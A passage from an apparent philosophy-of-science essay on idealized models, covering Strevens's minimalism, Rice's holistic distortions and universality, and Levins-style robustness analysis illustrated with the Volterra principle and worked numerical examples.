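James Woodward defines difference-makers differently. On his interventionist account, one factor causes another if some possible experimental change to the first would change the second, or its probability, without affecting it by any other route. A good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. A man's taking birth control pills does not explain why he isn't pregnant, because stopping them would make no difference. Strevens reaches the same conclusion because "He is not pregnant" follows without any mention of the pills. The two accounts differ on how much detail an explanation should include. Almost any change to the forces between molecules would change the exact pressure of a gas a little, so on Woodward's account those forces are among its causes. To explain why scientists often prefer a less detailed explanation,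 Woodward adds that the causes it cites should be just enough for the effect. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, disputes that this requirement explains the preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, she has also objected that the most detailed explanation will always answer the most questions about what would have happened otherwise, and so should always be the best on Woodward's account. Strevens avoids this objection because he treats surplus detail as a fault.

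### How far to loosen

Much of the criticism is of the cohesion requirement. Weatherson tests it on auctions of the right to drill for oil in the Gulf of Mexico. Each firm made a single bid for a tract of sea bed, and the highest bid won. Firms that already drilled in a neighboring tract, and so had a good idea of how much oil there was, made large profits on average. The others roughly broke even but kept bidding.

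The economists Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter explained this with a game between two bidders. One knows the tract's value, $x$, which lies between 0 and 1. The other knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither bidder would gain by changing strategy alone, the informed bidder offers $x/2$ and the uninformed bidder offers a random amount between 0 and 1/2. If the uninformed bidder offers $b$, it wins only when the tract is worth less than $2b$. Such tracts are worth $b$ on average, so it makes no profit.

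Weatherson thinks Strevens can accommodate the model's several idealizations. For instance, real neighbours know the value only approximately, but treating their knowledge as perfect makes no difference to the pattern of profits. But firms might arrive at the equilibrium in very different ways. They might reason their way to it, worry that rivals will discover their plans, or hire game theorists. Perhaps the firms that bid differently went out of business. These processes have little in common physically, so the explanation isn't cohesive, and by Strevens's standard it isn't good. Weatherson thinks it is good, and suggests that the relevant science, here economics, should set the standard of cohesion. Angela Potochnik raises a similar objection using the Lotka–Volterra equations. On Strevens's account, the equations alone give only shallow explanations because they cover such physically different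 predators and prey, but ecologists seem happy to explain with them.

Strevens could treat the fact that firms reach equilibrium as part of the framework. Weatherson replies that economists often want to explain that fact. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that Strevens tells explainers to balance cohesion against generality and accuracy but doesn't specify how to measure any of them.

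These problems are serious for a general theory of good explanation, but less serious for the defence of idealization. An economist can show that small errors in the neighbours' knowledge would not change the pattern of profits, and she can do so without deciding whether the various routes to equilibrium belong together.

### Distorted difference-makers in quantum chemistry

Strevens allows false statements only about factors that make no difference. But some successful models in chemistry seem to distort factors that do make a difference.

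In the 1960s the chemists Robert Burns Woodward and Roald Hoffmann worked out why some ring-forming reactions happen readily on heating and others do not. For example, butadiene and ethene combine into a ring of six carbon atoms, but two ethene molecules do not readily combine into a ring of four. To explain this, chemists treat the electrons as occupying orbitals, wave patterns that spread over the whole molecule and have positive and negative regions. A bond forms easily where the outermost filled orbital of one molecule meets the lowest empty orbital of the other with matching signs. For butadiene and ethene the signs match at both ends, so both new bonds can form together. For two ethenes the signs match at one end but are opposite at the other.

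Real electrons all affect one another, so they do not occupy separate orbitals. The simplest versions of the model leave out the repulsion between electrons altogether, although it is large. In a helium atom, which has only two electrons, ignoring it overstates their binding energy by 38 per cent. Chemists regard the model as explaining which reactions occur, even though it misdescribes the electron behaviour that causes them.

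Strevens might answer that repulsion changes the energies without changing which of the two reactions goes easily. That is a fair answer about repulsion, but the explanation also cites the orbitals, which are part of the distortion. A better answer is that the symmetry of the electrons' arrangement makes the difference, and the orbitals represent that symmetry correctly even though they misrepresent the individual electrons. But symmetry isn't a cause. If it makes the difference, then some difference-makers are not causes, which conflicts with Strevens's view that all explanation is causal.

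It seems reasonable to give up that claim. A chemist predicting which ring will form needs the model to be right about symmetry, whether or not philosophers call symmetry a cause. So the case counts against the causal part of Strevens's account but leaves the minimalist idea mostly intact. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* poses a more radical challenge, arguing that models can explain without representing the difference-makers accurately at all.

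### How does the modeller know?

Strevens's procedure starts from a completely accurate model, though he admits that scientists almost never build one. He uses the procedure to show how an idealized model relates to the truth. Scientists without a completely accurate model need another way to find out that a factor makes no difference.

The minimalist can't tell whether a factor makes a difference just by setting it to zero. Boyle's law can be derived without collisions, but that alone doesn't show that it could be derived with them. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that if the interactions hadn't dropped out of the more accurate derivation, it would have been wrong to conclude from the idealized one that they were irrelevant. So the minimalist can keep a false assumption in her model permanently, but she needs evidence that correcting it wouldn't change the result. This evidence often comes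 from a correction somebody has already made, as with the virial expansion. She doesn't need a complete description of the gas, because Luo and Chua's point that a partial comparison can be enough also applies here.

Jebeile and Kennedy (2015) argue in *Explaining with Models* that idealizations can help scientists find out what matters. They use a case from astrophysics to show how scientists can use an idealized model as a comparison to identify the relevant features of the real system.

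Sullivan and Khalifa discuss an economic example of such a comparison. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved that a firm's value does not depend on how much of its money comes from debt rather than shares, provided that everyone is rational and equally well informed and that there are no taxes or other costs. The value of real firms does depend on this, so economists can compare the two situations to look for the effects of taxes and the other factors missing from the model. But they learned that debt matters from statistics on real firms. If the statistics had shown that it doesn't, the model would have been a fairly realistic description, as Modigliani and Miller originally hoped, and economists could not have used it as a contrast.

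Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation raises the same question about causes. Schelling placed two kinds of people on a grid and let them move whenever fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours were of their own kind. The grid ended up segregated, although nobody in the model wanted to live only among their own kind. The model shows that mild preferences could be enough to produce segregation, but it leaves out the cost of moving and the racist laws and institutions that did much to segregate cities such as Baltimore. Researchers had to survey residents to find out whether preferences had contributed in real cities, and they found an effect. Jebeile and Kennedy are probably right that idealized models help scientists guess what matters, but scientists still have to test those guesses.

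### Exact values and rough values

Whether a factor makes a difference also depends on how the explainer describes the phenomenon. The exact speed of the brick makes no difference to whether the window breaks, but it affects where the pieces land. Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on an academic blog, points out that a factor may affect the exact value of a quantity and still be irrelevant to its having roughly that value.

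Weatherson's example is four petrol stations on one corner that nearly always charge the same price. An economist explains this by assuming that drivers can compare prices without any time or effort, that they always prefer to pay less and that all petrol is equally good. Any station that charged more would then lose all its customers. None of the assumptions is quite true. If comparing prices took no time or effort, for example, the stations would have no reason to put up such large signs. The time and effort are small enough to ignore when explaining the prices, but not when explaining the size of the signs.

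The economist decides what to explain, but that doesn't make irrelevance a matter of choice. Once she has asked why the four prices agree to within a cent, the facts about drivers determine whether the effort of comparing prices is small enough to leave out.

This dependence means that a claim of irrelevance is incomplete without a statement of how precise the result has to be. When the mole of carbon dioxide expands from 25 litres to 50, interactions between molecules make no difference to whether $PV$ stays constant to within 1 per cent, but they do affect whether it stays constant to within 0.1 per cent. Scientists often leave the margin unstated, which makes it unclear which factors they are entitled to ignore.

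### Does the falsehood itself add understanding?

Philosophers also disagree about how much a false assumption contributes when an idealized model helps someone understand a phenomenon. Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods" and regards them as central to scientific understanding, which in her view need not consist entirely of truths. Strevens is more cautious. He thinks an explanation has to be right about the factors that make a difference, but that the false assumption is still useful because it shows people which factors are irrelevant.

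Doyle and colleagues side with Elgin, arguing that assuming non-interacting particles makes the ideal gas law easier to derive, highlights what is irrelevant, contributes to an explanation and suggests new models. They give the example of liquid helium, whose particles do interact. Physicists who treat it as a gas of non-interacting particles can still predict that it will change state, at 3.3 kelvin. Real helium becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, at 2.17 kelvin. The predicted temperature is about 50 per cent too high, but the model correctly predicts a change.

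The philosopher Kareem Khalifa, who wrote that paper with Doyle, Egan and Noah Graham, later changed his mind. He and Emily Sullivan now argue that the falsehoods are merely convenient. The falsehoods make calculations easier or some feature stand out, but a more accurate derivation would yield the same insight with more work. The idealized model also yields the insight only because it agrees with the accurate one on the point in question. The virial expansion fits this description well.

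Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the false assumption is no more valuable as a contribution to knowledge even if, without it, scientists might never have noticed that interactions don't matter. Their deliberately silly example is a group of people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by believing that gas particles are conscious beings who have banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but we wouldn't think any better of it for that reason.

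More recently, in *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik asks why truth should be the default in this debate. She uses "veritism" to mean the view that explanations must be true or approximately true. She argues that an explanation has to produce understanding in people, and that people can often see a pattern only without the details that hide it. For example, game theorists explain cooperation among bacteria and among governments in the same way, by assuming that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Replacing this assumption with the actual genetics of the bacteria makes the explanation more accurate, but it then no longer covers governments or shows the pattern common to both. Potochnik also notes that scientists keep using the ideal gas law when they could easily use something more accurate.

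Cooperation is a good example against Sullivan and Khalifa, because the more accurate account doesn't seem to provide the same insight. It less clearly shows that falsehood itself is valuable. A biologist could truthfully say that many different systems of inheritance lead to roughly the same result, which would cover the bacteria and allow for the governments. Potochnik would probably reply, correctly, that nobody explains cooperation that way, but Sullivan and Khalifa can attribute that to convenience.

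Philosophers of physics have continued this discussion in work on effective theories, which describe what happens at one scale without the details of smaller scales. *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025) starts from the requirement that an explanation get the relevant parts right, and notes that many philosophers now require truth, or approximate truth, only of those parts. Weingarten (2026), in *Productive Idealizations for Scientific Understanding*, observes that if models are meant for drawing inferences about a target, idealized models should at first sight be on an equal footing with more accurate ones, which is hard to reconcile with the habit of calling idealized models false.

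This dispute matters less for judging inferences than its length suggests. Potochnik accepts that explanations must be accurate to some degree, and nobody in the debate thinks that making a false assumption is evidence that it is harmless. Picturing molecules that never collide may make it much easier for a student to see why $PV$ stays constant, but her reason for believing that it does so for carbon dioxide in a real vessel has to come from the virial expansion or from measuring the gas.

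## Distortions that cannot be removed one at a time

McMullin and Strevens both defend idealizations one at a time. A physicist checks the pendulum formula by restoring air resistance alone, and Strevens's procedure removes statements from a model one by one. The philosopher Collin Rice argues that nobody can do this with many of the best scientific models, because their falsehoods are too entangled with their truths.

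Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, finds three assumptions behind the usual defences of idealization. First, the real system must divide into features that matter to the phenomenon and features that don't. Second, the model must divide into an accurate part and an inaccurate part whose contributions can be told apart. Third, in a successful model, the accurate part must match the features that matter, so that the inaccurate part distorts only features that don't. Rice doesn't deny that some models meet these conditions, and the derivation of Boyle's law that ignores collisions between molecules seems to. He calls a model holistically distorted when its inaccuracies are found throughout the model.

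### An optimality model of diving ducks

Rice's main biological example in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* is a 2010 study of eiders, sea ducks that winter in the Arctic and dive for mussels. Diving yields the most energy in the middle of the feeding period, when the current is slack. Yet the ducks often dive most at the beginning and end, when the current is strong and diving yields the least.

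The biologists explained this with an optimality model, which works out the best option open to an animal and assumes that natural selection has led the population to it. They divided a tidal cycle of 372 minutes into one-minute steps. At each step a duck could rest on the water, dive, or climb onto the ice. Every choice used energy, and diving also brought some in, by amounts the biologists had estimated from earlier observations for currents of different speeds. The model also included how full the duck's stomach was and how much energy it had stored. The schedule that gained the most energy over the whole cycle resembled what the ducks did. Two simpler models, one based only on the time available and the other only on the net energy from each dive, fitted less well. The biologists concluded that the ducks were balancing the net energy from each dive against the slower processes of digestion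 and the tidal cycle.

This explanation relies on natural selection, but Rice argues that optimality models misdescribe selection. They typically assume that offspring are perfect copies of a single parent, that generations never overlap and that selection pressures never change. They also assume an infinite population, which removes drift. The duck model treats energy gained as a direct measure of fitness. No real population evolves like this, so the false assumptions concern selection, the factor that is supposed to make the difference.

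Rice then argues that biologists can't remove the false assumptions. To calculate a definite outcome, they use theorems about averages, which require huge numbers of statistically independent events. Without assuming an infinite population, they have no exact result to use in an explanation. He concludes that nobody can separate what the model's true assumptions contribute from what its false ones contribute. His last premise is that these models do explain, since rejecting them would mean rejecting much of what science is thought to have explained.

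Even if the mathematics needs an assumption, it doesn't follow that nobody can isolate its effect. Population geneticists who assume an infinite population also have equations for finite ones. In an infinite population, a variant that leaves 1 per cent more offspring always takes over. In an asexual population of 1,000, by a standard formula due to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, its chance of taking over is more than 99.99 per cent if half the population already carries it, but only about 2 per cent if a single individual does. Biologists can therefore find out where assuming an infinite population misleads them, even though the original derivation needs that assumption.

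Jay Odenbaugh, another philosopher, raised a similar objection about the Hardy–Weinberg model. It states that if two variants of a gene have shares $p$ and $q$, random mating produces the three possible pairs in the proportions $p^2$, $2pq$ and $q^2$, as long as nothing else disturbs them. Biologists can add selection or make the population finite. Replying to critics of his book *Leveraging Distortions*, Rice (2022) answers that these changes destroy the equilibrium that biologists use in their explanations, and that the added selection is itself highly idealized. The second answer would also rule out van der Waals's equation, which is idealized but still shows where the ideal gas law fails. The first is better, but the equation can be useful even when a population isn't exactly at the equilibrium, and a finite model shows how far from it chance is likely to move the population.

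Rice's argument is stronger for the assumptions about selection. Nobody has a record of how the eiders' habits evolved, so nobody could replace those false assumptions with true ones. But the explanation may not need such a record. It depends on the demands of diving and digestion and the speed of the current, which the biologists took from observation, and on the rough claim that selection favours ducks that feed efficiently. Rice himself thinks the model explains the behaviour by showing how it depends on constraints and trade-offs. If so, the model does have an accurate part, which describes the ducks' circumstances and very little of their evolution.

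Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, argues that even Galileo's pendulum resists correction. Part of the air's resistance to a real pendulum grows with the square of its speed. The usual method of adding small corrections then fails over long times, so physicists use another method, which assumes from the start that the pendulum keeps swinging regularly while the width of its swing slowly changes. Wayne considers this assumption ad hoc because it comes from watching pendulums and not from the equation. But a computer can solve the equation in small steps without this assumption, and physicists can compare the two results. The example shows only that a correction may need new mathematics, not that it can't be made.

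### Universality and the lattice gas

If a model is distorted throughout, the modeller needs some other reason to trust it. Rice mainly appeals to universality, the fact that systems that differ greatly in detail can behave alike on a large scale. Systems that share such behaviour form a universality class. If a false model is in the same class as a real system, scientists can study the model instead of the system.

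In a simple case from probability theory, the total of 100 dice and the number of heads in 100 coin tosses come from different processes, but each falls within two standard deviations of its average about 96 per cent of the time. This is because, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent amounts follows roughly the same bell-shaped curve whatever the separate amounts are like, as long as none dominates. Someone interested only in the shape of that curve could therefore study coins instead of dice. Because the theorem's conditions are explicit, she can also check whether a new case meets them.

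Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, apply this idea to a model of flowing fluids called the lattice gas automaton. Its particles are points on a triangular grid. At each time step, every particle moves in one of six directions to the next node. If particles meet at a node and their momenta add up to zero, they turn by 60 degrees. Otherwise they keep moving in the same direction.

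Real molecules have size, move at many speeds in every direction, and attract and repel one another in complicated ways. The lattice gas leaves all of this out, but when physicists average over thousands of particles and many steps, they get patterns very like those described by the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. In a pipe, for example, the simulated fluid moves fastest in the middle, and its speed falls towards the walls in a parabolic curve, as it does in a real fluid flowing smoothly.

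Batterman and Rice trace the match to three features that the lattice gas shares with ordinary fluids: each particle affects only its neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction. On their view, the model is explanatory because of an account of why all the other details are irrelevant, not because it shares these features. They call such an account a minimal model explanation.

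Nobody can tell by inspection which details those are. A lattice gas from the 1970s used a square grid with four directions. It failed to reproduce ordinary flow because its behaviour depended on how the flow was aligned with the grid. The shape of the grid therefore matters, and the later model avoids the problem because its six directions give enough symmetry.

To show that details are irrelevant, Batterman and Rice appeal to renormalization, a technique that repeatedly averages over small regions and rescales what is left. A toy version shows the idea. Suppose that each site in a long row is "up" with probability $p$, independently of the others. Replace every three sites with a single site that takes the majority's value. The new site is up with probability

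$$p' = 3p^2 - 2p^3 .$$

If $p$ starts at 0.6, five rounds bring it to 0.97. If it starts at 0.9, one round is enough. Both rows continue towards 1, where further averaging changes nothing, while any row that starts below one half goes to 0. So the final state depends only on whether $p$ starts above or below one half. Physicists use the term "fixed point" for a state that averaging no longer changes, and they put systems that reach the same fixed point in the same universality class.

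*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* adds that physicists can apply the full technique to boiling and similar changes only by assuming infinitely many particles. For any finite number, the equations give smooth curves with no abrupt break between liquid and gas. Rice infers that the assumption distorts the process that makes the difference. But the curve for a kettle of water is so steep that no instrument could distinguish it from a break. The infinite result is therefore a very good approximation to the real one, which seems enough to justify using it here.

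### Lange's objection

In 2015 the philosopher Marc Lange objected that belonging to the same class doesn't by itself explain anything. If shared membership allows the lattice gas to explain how water flows, it should also allow water to explain how the lattice gas behaves, and scientists never offer explanations like that. Lange pointed out that reaching the same fixed point is itself a feature the model and the water share, so Batterman and Rice still seem to be explaining by common features. He also saw no reason to reject an explanation that cites a fluid's symmetry merely because it doesn't explain the symmetry.

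*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They ask why such different fluids flow alike, and they answer with a mathematical demonstration that the differences don't matter. On this reading, the lattice gas doesn't explain the water. Without the demonstration, a physicist could still use the lattice gas to calculate or predict, but she couldn't rule out that the match was a coincidence, and she wouldn't know how far to rely on the model.

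This solves the problem about direction, but only by admitting that the false model explains nothing by itself. Rice (2020) makes a similar concession in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*. He writes that membership of a shared class is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation, and that it serves to justify inferences from the model to the real system. Inferences can safely run in both directions, since an engineer may learn about a ship from its scale model and about the scale model from the ship. So Lange's point about direction is no objection to using universality to justify inferences.

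His point about common features is a stronger objection to holism. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, develops it with apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. We can explain this without knowing why colour makes no difference to rolling or why all three are round. Povich adds that renormalization shows that certain details are irrelevant but not why. It also doesn't show why water has the symmetry that the lattice gas needs and a liquid crystal lacks. Physicists had to learn that by studying liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and so favour some directions over others.

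Povich seems right to conclude that the lattice gas explains because it represents the relevant features correctly. Water does not move on a grid, but the model implies that the fluid flows alike in every direction, which is true of water. Saatsi's four-node structure worked the same way, since its false description implied a less specific truth. Rice is still right that checking the assumptions one at a time would miss the symmetry of the flow, because it comes from the grid and the collision rule together, and both are false.

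D'Alessandro, in *Leveraging Distortions*, a review of Rice's book, also questions how much the lattice gas explains. The review complains that Rice seldom quotes scientists who call such models explanatory and relies mostly on his own judgement and that of other philosophers. D'Alessandro also notes that the lattice gas makes inaccurate predictions about fluids, and that a textbook has a section on "lattice gas diseases". Rice denies that Schelling's model comes close to completely explaining segregation in any real city. D'Alessandro asks in what sense the lattice gas explanation is more complete, and Rice's account doesn't seem to provide an answer.

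### Models with no particular target

Some models aren't meant to represent any real system. Instead, the modeller invents a situation to find out whether a certain pattern could arise in it. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) describes this practice, using the Hawk–Dove game as an example. John Maynard Smith and George Price used the game in the 1970s to study why animals of the same species often fight with restraint. Biologists at the time commonly explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether selection acting on individuals could produce it.

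In the game, two animals compete for a resource worth $V$. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury is a loss of $C$, which is greater than $V$. A dove threatens but retreats if its opponent attacks.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's average gain | $(V - C)/2$ | $V$ |
| Dove's average gain | 0 | $V/2$ |

Each type does better than the other when it is rare, so the population settles where both gain equally, at a hawk share of $V/C$. Restraint therefore survives even though no animal acts for the good of the species. If the resource is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 10, a fifth of the animals are hawks and every animal gains 0.8 on average.

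The game's assumptions include an infinite asexual population, opponents who meet at random, equally matched fighters and payoffs that never change. Rohwer and Rice argue that these are not Galilean idealizations, because adding the details of one species would defeat the model's purpose of covering many. They aren't minimalist either, since Maynard Smith and Price did not claim to have identified what caused restraint in any actual animal. Rohwer and Rice therefore call the model explanatory, meaning that it helps people understand how restraint could evolve, but deny that it is an explanation of restraint.

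The distinction is useful because it limits what the model can support. A biologist needs only one coherent counterexample to refute the claim that selection on individuals could never favour restraint. The game supplies one, provided that a large finite population would behave in nearly the same way. But it doesn't show that selection on individuals caused restraint in deer or snakes. To show that, a biologist would need facts about those animals, such as how the harm from injury compares with the value of what they are fighting over.

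### Who has to show that the class exists

Universality gives a modeller a reason to trust a false model only if the model and its target belong to the same universality class. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* states that scientists may use the model if they can show that the behaviour is universal and that the model belongs to the class. The person drawing the inference therefore has to show that both conditions hold, and a critic doesn't have to prove that some neglected detail matters.

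If a universality class is just a set of systems that behave alike, then placing a model in its target's class because the two have behaved alike so far only restates that observation. To support a new inference, the modeller needs either a result like the central limit theorem, which states the conditions for membership, or agreement between the model and its target on several quantities that she didn't use to build the model.

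Studies of bacterial colonies provide an example of such evidence. The Eden growth model starts with one occupied site on a grid and repeatedly fills a random empty site next to an occupied one. It ignores movement, death and differences between cells. It belongs to the Kardar-Parisi-Zhang class of models, in which the roughness of the growing edge at first increases as the cube root of time, so an edge takes eight times as long to become twice as rough. Rice describes how a team led by Juan Bonachela compared a model from this class with real colonies in 2011 and found that one of the exponents describing the roughening did not reliably match. The team then replaced the model's constantly changing randomness with randomness fixed in place. This put the model in a different class, which matched all the exponents they had observed.

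The team could discover that their first choice was wrong, which gives some support to their second. But they chose the new class because it fitted, and McMullin would have asked for an independent reason, such as evidence that the surface under the colony was uneven. Rice's case of ponds on melting Arctic sea ice rests on a narrower resemblance. Climate scientists found that such ponds change from simple to convoluted shapes at an area of about 100 square metres, and treated the change as a phase transition to borrow methods from physics. The pattern held for hundreds of thousands of ponds, which is good evidence about their shapes but weaker evidence that they resemble a material changing phase in other respects.

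Membership in a universality class also depends on the question being asked. Rice considers two models of lifetime income, one based on a person's years of education and the other also on the parents' education. He says that whether they share a class is an empirical matter that depends on whether the parents' education makes a difference to the pattern of interest. The minimalist had to answer nearly the same question. Universality can sometimes settle it for thousands of details at once, as renormalization does, but the modeller still can't avoid the question.

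Outside physics, scientists often have nothing comparable to renormalization. Besides the lattice gas, Batterman and Rice discuss the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species produce equal numbers of males and females. If males are scarce, parents who produce sons have more grandchildren on average, so males become more common until the advantage disappears. The argument assumes that sons and daughters cost the same to raise, which isn't true of bees. Povich notes that Batterman and Rice don't say what mathematical method would establish the class in such cases. Thomas Gisiger, whom Rice quotes with approval, suggests that ecologists study the simplest conceivable model in the same class as their ecosystem, but they can do this only after finding out what the class is.

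If nobody has shown that a class exists, the claim that a model and its target both belong to it is a hypothesis. It may be worth testing, but it adds no support beyond what the model's predictions already provide. The eider model predicted the ducks' diving better than two simpler models did. That is a reason to trust it about when eiders dive under similar tides, but not about how the habit evolved.

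## Robustness analysis: deriving the same result from different assumptions

Ecologists rarely have a theory like Newton's that lets them calculate how much error an idealization causes, or a theorem that puts a model and a real population in the same universality class. In 1966 the American ecologist Richard Levins proposed another way to decide which of a false model's results to trust. He advised ecologists to study a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. He meant that if the models lead to similar results, those results depend fairly little on the simplifications.

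Philosophers use the term "robustness analysis" for deriving a result again under different assumptions to see what it depends on. Most accept that it can show which assumptions a result needs. Since 1993, philosophers have disagreed about whether it also gives a reason to believe the result.

### Why modellers keep several models

Levins thought that no single model of a population could be as general, realistic and precise as an ecologist would like. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* (Plutynski, 2006) describes Levins's three strategies, each of which gives up one of these qualities for the other two. Levins didn't define the qualities exactly, but two of his critics, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober, did in 1993. By their definitions, one model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it includes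 more of the variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it predicts a definite number.

Plutynski's example of a general and precise but unrealistic model comes from the geneticist Motoo Kimura. It assumes that some mutations have no effect on survival or reproduction. A population of $N$ animals carries $2N$ copies of each gene, so if each copy mutates at rate $u$, then $2Nu$ new mutations appear in every generation. Each has a $1/(2N)$ chance of eventually spreading through the whole population. The product is $u$, so neutral mutations replace one another at the mutation rate, whatever the population size. Hardly any gene meets Kimura's assumptions exactly, but geneticists can use his result as a baseline. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared a gene in closely related species of fruit fly. They found more differences between the species at sites that alter the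 protein than expected from neutral mutation, and they inferred that natural selection had favoured some of the changes.

Orzack and Sober denied that modellers have to trade these virtues against one another. A model in which crowding slows a population's growth includes the model without crowding as a special case, since a modeller can set the effect of crowding to zero. The larger model is therefore more realistic and at least as general. Plutynski replied that Levins meant the trade-off as a practical difficulty, not a logical law, which seems the better reading. A biologist who uses the larger model to make numerical predictions has to estimate the effect of crowding in each population she studies, and she may not have the data.

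If no one model will serve every purpose, scientists have a reason to keep several. Weisberg calls this multiple-models idealization. Unlike in Galilean idealization, the modeller doesn't expect to replace the models later with a single more complete one, and each model can leave out some of the difference-makers, all of which a minimalist model should contain. Weisberg's example in *Three Kinds of Idealization* is the United States National Weather Service, which used three large models of the atmosphere, each with its own idealizations, because it forecast better with all three than with any one.

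Such models may contradict one another, so it is unclear what to believe when several are applied to the same question. Robustness analysis partly solves this problem by identifying the results on which they agree.

### From agreement to a conditional

In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) divides the method into four steps. First, the modeller examines a varied group of models for a shared result. Second, she looks for their common structure, meaning the assumptions that produce the result in every model. In the simplest cases, this structure is the same mathematics in each model, and she can prove that the result follows from it. If the models use different kinds of mathematics, she may have to rely on her judgement of which parts correspond.

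The third step is to interpret the mathematics as a claim about the world. Weisberg calls this claim a robust theorem, and it always takes the form of a conditional: other things being equal, if a system has the common structure, it will show the shared result. Finally, the modeller varies the assumptions further to find out when the structure no longer leads to the result. If she does this thoroughly, she may be able to replace the vague "other things being equal" with a list of conditions.

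A robust theorem doesn't establish that any real system has the common structure. A biologist who uses one to explain what happened to a particular population of fish also has to show that the structure is present there and that nothing else is interfering with it.

### The Volterra principle

During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic declined, and fishery statistics showed that predators had come to make up a larger share of the fish. After the war fishing recovered and the share fell again. The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with the equations that now bear his name and that of Alfred Lotka:

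$$V' = rV - aVP, \qquad P' = baVP - mP$$

Here $V$ is the number of prey, $P$ is the number of predators, and the dash marks a rate of change. Without predators, the prey multiply at rate $r$. Predators catch prey at a rate set by $a$, and each catch produces $b$ new predators on average. Predators die at rate $m$.

The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Dividing the first equation by $V$ gives $V'/V = r - aP$, where the left side is the rate of change of the logarithm of $V$. Over a full cycle $V$ returns to where it started, so the average of $r - aP$ is zero and the number of predators averages $r/a$. In the same way, the number of prey averages $m/(ba)$. These averages are also the equilibrium values, at which neither population would change.

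Fishing removes both predators and prey, so in the equations it lowers $r$ and raises $m$. A poison that harmed both would do the same. With the invented values $r = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, there are on average 10 predators and 25 prey. If a poison lowers $r$ by 0.2 and raises $m$ by 0.2, the average falls to 8 predators and rises to 35 prey. The prey increase even though the poison kills some of them, because it also kills their predators. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle. It would account for the Adriatic figures, although the statistician Egon Pearson disputed those figures in 1927.

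The equations are so unrealistic that this result could be an artifact of their false assumptions. They imply, for example, that prey without predators would multiply for ever. An ecologist can correct this by adding a ceiling $K$, the largest number of prey that the environment can support, which changes the prey's growth term to $rV(1 - V/K)$. Weisberg derives a formula for the new ratio of predators to prey and shows that poison still lowers it. With the invented values and a ceiling of 100, poison lowers the ratio from 0.30 to about 0.15.

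With the ceiling added, the cycles die out. Both populations settle to steady numbers, and each small swing is only about a quarter as large as the one before it. The endless cycles therefore depended on the false assumption of unlimited growth, whereas the effect of the poison did not. An ecologist who had only the original model could not have known which result depended on that assumption, since both follow from the model.

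Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, tested the principle more widely by changing a model's numerical values, the causes it includes, and the kind of mathematics it uses. For the third change, they replaced equations with computer simulations in which individual animals move, eat, breed and die partly by chance. They concluded that the principle is robust to all three kinds of change.

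Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, replaced several of the separate derivations with a single proof. Let the prey's growth rate per head be $r f(V)$, where $f$ never increases as prey become more numerous, and let each predator catch prey at a rate $p(V)$ that always increases with their number. In suitable units, the equations become

$$V' = rVf(V) - p(V)P, \qquad P' = p(V)P - mP .$$

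At equilibrium $p(V) = m$, so if poison raises the predators' death rate $m$, the number of prey $V$ must rise. The ratio of predators to prey is $r f(V)/p(V)$. This ratio must fall, because poison lowers $r$ and the extra prey raise $p$ without raising $f$. The proof covers Volterra's original equations, the version with a ceiling, and a third model, from Weisberg, that limits how much predators can eat.

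Räz concludes that these models are all examples of one general model, rather than independent models. An ecologist can learn more from the proof than from a list of models with the same result, because the proof identifies the two features that produce that result. The proof doesn't cover the simulations, which use a different kind of mathematics, or models in which predators interfere with one another.

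### Where the principle fails

Predators may fight over territory or spread disease when they are crowded. We can represent this simply by subtracting $cP^2$ from the predators' equation, so that each predator's risk of dying increases with the number of other predators. If $c$ is 0.2 and the prey have no ceiling, the populations settle at an equilibrium that is still $P = r/a$ for the predators but becomes $V = (m + cP)/(ba)$ for the prey. The table compares all three models, with the same invented values and the same poison.

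| Model | Predators | Prey | Ratio of predators to prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 10 → 8 | 25 → 35 | 0.40 → 0.23 |
| With a prey ceiling of 100 | 7.5 → 5.2 | 25 → 35 | 0.30 → 0.15 |
| With predator crowding | 10 → 8 | 125 → 115 | 0.080 → 0.070 |

The ratio falls in every row, but with crowding the number of prey falls too. The poison adds 0.2 to each predator's death rate, but it also reduces the number of predators from 10 to 8, which relieves the crowding and lowers the death rate by 0.4. Each surviving predator is therefore less likely to die than before, so the predators can sustain themselves on fewer prey. If the poison changes $r$ and $m$ by equal amounts, as here, the prey increase only when $c$ is smaller than $a$. For instance, when $c$ is 0.05, they rise from 50 to 55.

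The wording of the principle therefore matters. Weisberg and Reisman state that in any system where more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators, a poison that harms both will, other things being equal, increase the prey and decrease the predators. The model with crowding meets their condition, yet its prey decrease. A claim about only the ratio of prey to predators would have held in all three models.

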